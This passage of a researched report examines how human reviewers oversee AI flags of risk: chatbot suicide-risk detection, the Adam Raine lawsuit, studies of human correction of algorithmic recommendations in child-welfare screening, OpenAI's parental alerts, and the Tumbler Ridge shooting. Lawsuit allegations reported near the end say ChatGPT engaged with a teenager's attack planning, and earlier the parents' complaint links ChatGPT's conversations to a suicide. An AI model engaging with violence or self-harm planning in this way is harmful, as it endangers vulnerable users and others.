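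That produced more false positives than the clinicians could sustainably review, so for the December batch the team required flags in at least three of the four runs. The clinicians received 68 conversations, of which 35 were true positives, raising the precision of their queue from 16% to 51%. The stricter threshold seems to have missed few serious cases, since among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, the clinicians found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis resources.

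To look for cases the judge had missed, clinicians also read 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's results. Six contained signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones. Its sensitivity in this sample was 100%, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. Clinicians would have to read many thousands of ordinary conversations to estimate the sensitivity precisely, and few companies are likely to pay for that.

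The study also offers a way round the limits of reviewing only what a filter flags, which is to give conversations a second route to the reviewers. Among the conversations that the judge flagged, Ash's classifier had caught 456 and missed 80 that clinicians then confirmed as real risks. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier would have found only 85% of the risk in that group. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which the classifier later failed to recognise. The chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources. It offered them in 77 of the 80 cases that the classifier missed.

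### How many users are at risk

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.1% in the worked example is of the same order of magnitude, though it counts conversations rather than users or messages. The share was 1% in the random sample from Ash, which is unsurprising for a mental health app whose users had agreed to share data for research.

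OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. The estimates depend on automatic detection of rare events, so they have the same weaknesses as the filters. They probably leave out users who hide their intentions well.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million. OpenAI did not publish a separate rate for minors. If the same rate applied to them, about 150,000 of the 100 million would show such signs each week. Spending five minutes on each would take 12,500 hours a week, the work of more than 300 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms. At the precision in the worked example, false alarms would multiply that workload roughly twelvefold.

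A company that keeps its review team small therefore has to set a high threshold, limit review to certain accounts or leave flags waiting. If reviewers start with the highest scores, they see the worst messages sooner, but users whose risk is real but less plainly worded wait longer.

### How far clinicians agree

The 85% in the worked example depends on knowing which conversations are dangerous. In practice, that usually means asking clinicians, who don't always agree.

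OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 of its models' responses in serious mental health situations. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. These figures don't measure how well clinicians agree on whether a user is in danger, or how accurate reviewers are.

The Ash study comes closer. Its psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations (97%) when they recorded whether there were signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and whether the user had received crisis resources. That agreement doesn't show that their judgments were correct. It is also easier to agree on these questions than on what makes a good reply, and most of the conversations contained no risk. A company reviewer asked to judge whether a threat is "credible and imminent", the wording in California's law, has a harder question to answer.

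Simulated users offer a partial solution, because researchers can decide in advance how much danger each one is in. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used ten such users, whose risk ranged from none to immediate and who differed in how openly they talked about it. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists independently rated each of 90 conversations between these users and general chatbots. A limit of 20 turns or 4,000 words kept the work manageable but made the conversations far shorter than the exchanges some teenagers have with a chatbot over several months.

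### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's systems detected the danger many times and that the company took no effective action.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* says OpenAI's moderation software analysed every message and image and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. It says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded their son's age. On this account, the main obstacle was neither estimating his age nor scoring his messages. The parents say OpenAI could stop conversations and flag messages for human review, but chose not to use these abilities for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

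If those numbers are right, a different threshold would have made little difference. Even a rule that ignored everything below 90% would have produced 23 flags on one boy's account. The system seems to have lacked a step that sent flagged messages to a human reviewer, preferably one who saw them all together. A reviewer who saw each message separately might not have noticed that they were becoming more frequent.

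His last photograph showed preparations for suicide, but the complaint says the moderation software scored it 0% for self-harm. At that score, no usable threshold would have flagged the image on its own. A system that also considered the earlier conversations might have flagged it, and the complaint argues that OpenAI had the technology to do this. The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation that gives the software's accuracy in detecting self-harm as up to 99.8%, a figure that is hard to interpret when such content is rare.

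OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its court filing, it says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had several significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also lists "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people, including ones he trusted.

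OpenAI's public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, but it does not address the flagged messages. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals suggests that the software often detected that something was wrong, which is consistent with the parents' account of the flags. The figure doesn't show whether a human review would have saved him. OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the company sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity.

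No trial has tested these claims. A California court has coordinated the case with others against the company under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) reports that there were about two dozen such lawsuits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. Swift thinks the litigation could last for years.

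In September 2025, five months after Adam's death, OpenAI introduced alerts to parents. When its systems detect possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the alerts as part of the controls for linked accounts, so a teenager in Adam's position would first have to link accounts by accepting a parent's invitation or sending one.

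## How well people correct an AI system's recommendations

When a reviewer receives a flagged conversation or a risk score, software has already suggested an answer. The reviewer can confirm it, correct a mistake or overturn an answer that was right. The example with a million conversations assumed that reviewers recognise 85% of the dangerous ones they see. Researchers have mostly studied this step elsewhere, in experiments with doctors, students and paid online workers, and at hotlines where staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

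### What a person adds on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured task would on average have done better using only the stronger of the two.

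Which one was stronger made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the people. When the AI was better, adding a person produced worse results than the AI's own, by 0.54. One team of researchers saw both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate AI systems:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
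| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

Some arithmetic shows how review can lower accuracy. Suppose the AI's recommendation is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Then:

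accuracy after review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s, where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, c is the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. If the AI is right 73% of the time, c must be more than 2.7 times s. If the AI is right 95% of the time, c must be more than 19 times s. A reviewer whose c and s stay the same can therefore start to lower accuracy as the AI improves.

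The meta-analysis has limits that matter for decisions about children. Results varied widely between experiments, and in most of the tasks people chose from a fixed set of options. Average accuracy also usually counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who gets a few easy cases wrong but identifies the one child in serious danger could lower the average and still be worth employing.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) studied generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors.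 But the pattern matches the earlier one almost exactly, and the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

In the update, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the link may not be causal, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. In most of the older decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and only three experiments gave them separate parts in advance.

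### Automation bias and its opposite

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. At a child-abuse hotline, an error of omission might leave a child in danger, and an error of commission might send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong.

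People can also trust software too little. After seeing a system make mistakes, some people ignore its advice even when the system is more accurate than they are, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Reviewers who dismiss false alarms all day might well develop it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias. Giving people some control over an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. Much of the work on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems, so it is only a rough guide to how a social worker or content reviewer behaves.

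The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues report this only for the comparison with people working alone. Explanations can make both right and wrong answers more convincing. In one study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, explanations of Facebook's News Feed helped users understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

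One aim of Article 14 is to make overseers aware of automation bias, but this awareness gives them no new information about the child. A teacher who knows that people over-trust marking software still has to read the essay to find any mistake in the mark.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory system

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. In their experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a discriminatory system, others from one programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with volunteers from the experiment, experts on fair AI and policymakers.

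According to the European Commission's summary, the professionals were equally likely to follow either system. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. The Lab concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The overseers may not have trusted the AI blindly, since EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier reported that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts can be true if the overseers gave little weight to either system. In that case, the problem was at least partly their own biases, and warning them about automation bias would not have helped much.

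Reviewers also can rarely tell from one applicant's file whether a system treats women worse than men, so finding such a pattern calls for continuous oversight rather than case review.

The experiment involved decisions about jobs and loans for adults, so its numbers don't apply to decisions about children. But its participants were professionals, so its results deserve more weight than those from a study of online volunteers.

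### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green goes further, arguing from similar evidence that people mostly cannot do the job that human oversight laws assume they can. He also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it reassures the public, helps agencies justify flawed algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for mistakes.

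Suppose a county wants to use an inaccurate model to decide which families to investigate, and it answers critics by saying that a trained screener makes every final decision. If the screener can't spot the model's errors, having a screener doesn't solve the problem, but the county's answer may still be enough to get the model approved.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could adopt the system.

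One reply is that Green's standard for success may be too high. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail, and cite Green to say that it is sometimes beyond human ability, but they describe several ways it can reduce harm. A person can take over when the system reaches its limits, or detect and correct particular errors. The most demanding goal is for the person and the system to perform better together than either does alone, and oversight can be useful without reaching it. This is a fair point about rare, severe errors, though an agency could also use it to excuse a reviewer who makes ordinary decisions worse.

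Another reply is that people in some workplaces do catch an AI system's errors. The best evidence comes from child protection. It counts against a sweeping version of Green's claim about human ability, but not against the demand for proof, since researchers could gather it only because Allegheny County let them examine its data and staff.

### How a score enters a hotline worker's decision

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes call screening in Allegheny County. The screener gathers information about the report, assesses the child's safety and makes a recommendation before running the tool that produces the score. A supervisor then reads the whole report, including the score, and makes the final decision.

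The first version of the tool, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, combined a model that predicted removal from home with one that predicted a new report to the hotline. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If the removal score was 18 or more, a "mandatory screen-in" label appeared, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The current equivalent is the "high-risk protocol".

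Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. In one case, the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20 because the family had many earlier reports and had often used public mental health services, but the caseworker wanted no investigation because the child was already in custody. In another, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother who had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed psychiatric medicine. The caseworker thought the allegation was serious, found a similar earlier report, and planned to override the tool.

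Both judgements relied on facts that staff said the score did not properly take into account. The caseworkers were deciding a broader question, with the score as one piece of evidence, rather than checking the model's calculation.

### What staff did when the score was wrong

A software fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study how staff responded when the tool sometimes showed them the wrong score. For more than a year after the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros. The researchers compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen in 11,802 reports where staff were free to decide.

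When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The agency went on to provide services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. This is a useful check because the investigators who visit families don't see the score.

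Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. Outside the highest range of scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff discounted overestimates. Some families may have faced an investigation because of a database error, but the data cannot show how many.

The study does not prove that any staff noticed the fault. They could still look up the correct records, and may have formed their own view from those and from the call. Doing so would protect children just as well in these cases, but it takes a different skill from detecting an error in a score. Most of the errors were also small, and the researchers judged staff against the corrected score, which is only a prediction.

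Staff still paid attention to the tool, however. After the tool's launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% of the cases that would have qualified before the launch.

### Racial disparities with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. In their first analysis, the county would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With the decisions staff actually made, the gap was 9 points.

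The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset, and they repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the new results for the share of children investigated.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
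| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison is imperfect because the county would have investigated about 59% of these children under the hypothetical rule, while staff investigated about 47%. But the gap would also have been wider than the staff's under a much stricter rule of investigating only children with the mandatory label. The county would then have investigated 32.5% of the Black children and 20.8% of the white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

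A smaller gap does not show whether staff chose the right children. Cheng and colleagues originally found that the tool alone would have been more accurate (51.0%) than staff using it (46.5%). With the corrected data, staff using the tool were more accurate (50.4%) than the tool alone (48.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy. The measure was also weak, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, and the decision to investigate can itself affect both.

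In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the tool-only scenario purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. Using data from 2010 to 2020, they compared real decisions before and after the tool was introduced and estimated that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. The effects were largest for high-risk reports, where the tool usually defaults to an investigation.

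The staff and the tool may therefore have corrected each other's errors. Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, so an independent replication would be useful. The before-and-after comparison also assumes that the rates for Black and white children would otherwise have moved in parallel, though the earlier trends were consistent with this.

### The Colorado field experiment

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) is the only study in this group to use random assignment. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Social workers could see a score from a tool similar to Allegheny's for a randomly chosen set of households, but not for the rest. Each household stayed in its group if someone reported it again.

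Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate. After hearing the full allegation, they could look up the score if one was available, and their notes show that they did so at least 73% of the time. The score summarised the family's history but not the new allegation. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the county would remove the child within two years, and even a score of 20 meant only a 48% chance.

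Before the trial, the workers practised on examples that showed why the score could not decide a case by itself. The law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history may score highly even if the new complaint doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills then used statewide hospital records to follow the children. They combined six types of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

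These results are encouraging but fragile. The p-value for injuries was 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. They found no significant change in removals or new reports to the hotline. The county was mostly white and the sample included only 170 Black children, so the apparent reductions in racial disparities are very uncertain.

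When staff had the score, they seem to have chosen better among the lower-scoring families. They did not investigate more families overall or focus on those with the highest scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the score had been available, compared with 6% otherwise. Teams with the score also referred more often in their notes to siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those in which staff expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that staff with the score needed less effort to piece together a family's history and so had more attention for the new allegation.

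In the trial, researchers randomly assigned access to the score, and people made all the decisions. The trial therefore shows how an algorithm can improve human judgement, as AI usually did in the meta-analyses, but it does not directly show whether people improve an algorithm's recommendations.

Grimon and Mills could not test a group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they modelled one. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did slightly better when staff used it than when it decided alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They also examined children with a score of 20 whom staff chose not to investigate. These children later suffered much more harm than average when staff worked without the algorithm, but only slightly more when staff had it. Requiring staff who had the algorithm to investigate every such child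 would therefore have gained little, which is some evidence for letting staff override high scores.

### When review has added accuracy

The hotline results look better than the laboratory ones partly because the researchers measured different things. Laboratory studies usually mark each answer right or wrong. The Allegheny studies compared decisions with a corrected score or looked at racial gaps, and the Colorado trial counted hospital visits. None of these hotline studies shows that people and software together made more correct decisions than the better of the two would have made alone.

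But the hotline staff also had advantages that many experimental participants lack. These probably helped them correct more wrong recommendations (a higher *c* in the earlier formula), spoil fewer right ones (a lower *s*), or both. Either change increases the accuracy that review adds.

**Staff had information that the software lacked.** They knew what the caller had said. In Allegheny, they could also look up the correct records when the fault corrupted the software's inputs. A reviewer with the same information as the software can correct it only by interpreting that information better.

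**Experience of deciding without the score.** Allegheny's staff had screened calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later, who have always worked with a score, would do as well. If not, a county's oversight could weaken over the years even if its rules stayed the same.

Staff had the authority to depart from the score, and they often did. In Allegheny, they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a case with the mandatory label uninvestigated, but about a third of those cases still went without an investigation.

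At the end of the Colorado trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and did not capture every future risk. People who know what a score leaves out are more likely to disagree with it when they should.

Discussion with colleagues may also have helped. Colorado's teams had to agree unanimously, and Allegheny's caseworkers often asked one another for advice. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time in a child-protection agency, so their separate effects are unknown. The first condition has the strongest support, because it explains both how staff could act correctly despite a faulty score and why the Colorado teams improved without following the scores closely.

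Human review also helps only if the software makes enough errors to correct. If the software is almost always right, even a careful reviewer may do more harm than good on average, and it could be better to send people only the cases in which the software is uncertain or a mistake would have severe consequences.

### From hotlines to chatbot transcripts

A correction rate from a child-abuse hotline can't be applied to someone reviewing a teenager's conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot reviewer may have only the text that the software has already scored, with no county records to check and no caller to question. In Allegheny, a supervisor who needs more information can send a worker to the family's home.

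A person reviewing chatbot transcripts could also have an advantage over hotline staff. A transcript may contain months of a child's own words, while a hotline worker usually hears a brief account from a teacher, doctor or police officer. The missing records alone therefore don't mean that transcript reviewers must do worse.

Hotline staff and chatbot reviewers also answer different questions. Hotline staff use a two-year forecast to decide whether a family needs an investigation in the coming days, while a chatbot reviewer may have to decide whether a child will attempt suicide tonight. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a correct answer exists at the time, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions. The chatbot reviewer's task involves both diagnosis and prediction, so it is hard to say whether to expect too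 much reliance on the AI or too little.

Reviewers also can't count on learning from their mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that after making a recommendation, Allegheny's screeners never found out what happened to the family. A chatbot company may know even less about what happens to a child after the child closes the app.

A reviewer's overall accuracy is as misleading as a filter's. In the example with a million conversations, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be correct about 92% of the time. A company needs to measure separately how many dangerous conversations its reviewers dismiss and how many harmless ones they escalate.

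It could do this by adding simulated conversations with a known level of danger to the reviewers' ordinary queue. Some reviewers would see the software's score, and others would judge the same conversations without it. Comparing both groups with the software alone would show whether the reviewers add anything, and whether they would add more if they formed their own opinion first.

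## What chatbot companies' reviewers decide and whom they tell

When OpenAI's software flags a ChatGPT conversation that may involve violence, trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for closer review, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI usually tells no one except the user, but in a few cases it informs a parent or the police.

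| What OpenAI finds | Whom it tells |
|---|---|
| Signs of acute distress in a teenager with a linked account | The linked parent |
| Signs of disordered eating in a teenager with a linked account (since September 2026) | The linked parent |
| Violent conversations that lead to a ban on a linked teenager's account | The linked parent |
| An imminent and credible risk that a user will harm others | The police |

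Parents are alerted at a much lower level of certainty than the police are. When OpenAI introduced alerts to parents in September 2025, it accepted that some would be false alarms and said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent.

Under these rules, companies normally don't refer suicide and self-harm cases to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring such cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when to make exceptions for teenagers, for example if a life was in immediate danger and nobody could reach a parent.

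### What a linked parent learns

If OpenAI's small team of trained reviewers sees signs of acute distress in a teenager's messages, OpenAI alerts the parent by email, text message or push notification. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alert describes what OpenAI detected and any action it took on the account. Alerts about self-harm also link to helplines and other support.

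Parents never see the conversation. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, told Axios that the company wanted to balance teenagers' privacy with giving parents enough information to act on (*How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work*).

The alerts may not give parents enough information. Two that testers received in August and September 2026 included the child's name and the general subject, which was suicide or self-harm in one and disordered eating in the other, but not when the conversation took place. A parent who reads such an alert in the morning can't tell whether the child wrote about suicide last night or earlier in the week.

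The alert takes time because a person reviews the case first. When the parental controls launched in 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that alerts would probably come hours after a flag. OpenAI's target is now one hour.

### Do the alerts arrive?

The Spanish newspaper El País tested the system in 2025 with an invented 15-year-old called Mario. Over several hours, he told ChatGPT about signs of an eating disorder and finally wrote that he was going to say goodbye to the world. His "parents" had received no alert when the conversation ended, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper. A test with one invented user can't show how often parents receive no alert, and one might still have arrived hours later.

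Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a much larger test. The American children's advocacy group ran it between July and September 2026, before and after OpenAI launched new features for teenagers on 18 August. In one part, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and played one of four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. Two of the four were Amara, 14, who asks for a plan to end her life, and Priya, 13, who asks how to cut herself more deeply. All the conversations were explicit from the first few exchanges.

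In the other part, testers spent weeks sending prompts on many mental health conditions from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand which prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number.

| Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | 5 to 60 minutes of explicit crisis conversation | None |
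| One account, before the August launch | 990 prompts, of which 541 warranted a crisis resource | Two, arriving 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message |
| One account, after the launch | 450 prompts, of which 251 warranted a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour |

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious any one conversation is. If so, a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after a year of using ChatGPT for homework may be no better protected than one with a new account.

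That is possible, but the test can't establish it. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts had been linked for less. The new accounts were also free, while the accounts that produced alerts were paid. And someone who sends hundreds of prompts gives the software hundreds of chances to flag one, even if it ignores history.

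Outsiders also cannot tell which step failed. The software may never have flagged Amara's messages, which would call for a lower threshold, or a reviewer may have read them and decided against an alert, which would call for better training or more staff. The 541 and 251 prompts are not counts of missed alerts, since a message can warrant a helpline number without warranting an alert to a parent. But explicit requests for a suicide plan clearly do warrant an alert, and on these new accounts a child could make them for up to an hour without any parent hearing about it.

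Faster alerts are feasible, at least on a smaller scale. When Common Sense Media tested AI mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

OpenAI could answer many of these questions from its own records. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky of Common Sense Media asked in August 2026 how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system misses a case. The figures for January to June 2026 on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page include 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but no counts of parental alerts or of OpenAI's warnings to the police.

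### Teenagers without a linked parent

Parents can receive alerts only if they have linked their account with their teenager's. A teenager can link with only one parent or guardian and can end the link at any time, though the parent is then notified. Alerts stop when OpenAI identifies the user as 18.

Teenagers who claim to be adults are outside the system too, unless OpenAI's age prediction identifies them. Over seven days, Common Sense Media's testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that it was talking to a 13-year-old, but OpenAI didn't move any of the accounts to the teenage settings.

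If a reviewer reads messages about suicide from a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's, the reviewer may have nobody to tell. OpenAI has no parent's contact details, and under its August 2025 policy it does not call the police. The teenager then depends on ChatGPT's replies. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in 88% of its replies to prompts about suicide or self-harm that warranted help before the new features launched in August, and in 77% afterward. The testers used linked accounts, and the new features may not have caused the drop, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

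### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's rules on calling the police came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI staff had reviewed the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and decided not to report her.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account. It did not contact the police because, according to the letter, it did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

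Van Rootselaar was 18 at the time of the attack, so she may have been 17, and still a child, when the reviewers read her messages in June 2025. OpenAI had not yet introduced its alerts to parents.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it.

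After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting users who return after a ban, but says it discovered this account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils, aged 12 and 13, and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself.

Sixteen days later, O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

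In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter to the town's residents for not alerting the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*.

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, followed on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*).

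The plaintiffs go further than the press reports, alleging that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They allege that the company's global affairs team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators with Altman's approval. An amended complaint filed in December says the company rejected the recommendation twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that Lehane or Altman took part in the decision.

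| | OpenAI's account | Press reports | Plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff saw | No credible and imminent planning | Some saw signs of possible real violence | Investigators found a credible threat |
| Who decided | Neither Lehane nor Altman | Management | Lehane's team, with Altman's approval |
| Why they did not call the police | The case did not meet the threshold | The company said it did not meet the threshold | Concern for OpenAI's reputation and valuation |

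No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI asked the court in December to dismiss the lawsuits, and a hearing on that request is due on 11 February 2027. A judge ruled on 3 December that most of the conversations could become public, which may help outsiders judge what information the reviewers had.

### Why nobody called the police

The software flagged content from the first account and people read it, so a more sensitive filter would have made no difference in June 2025. The case went no further because of the threshold for a referral, the way the company made the decision, or both.

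If OpenAI's account is right, the problem was the threshold, because a rule that requires evidence of imminent planning will miss people who talk about violence for months without naming a school or a date. OpenAI's new criteria address this.

If the plaintiffs are right, the company would have to change who decides as well as the criteria, because managers who overruled the investigators once could do so again. The press reports fit either explanation, since conscientious people can easily disagree about whether a threat is "credible and imminent".

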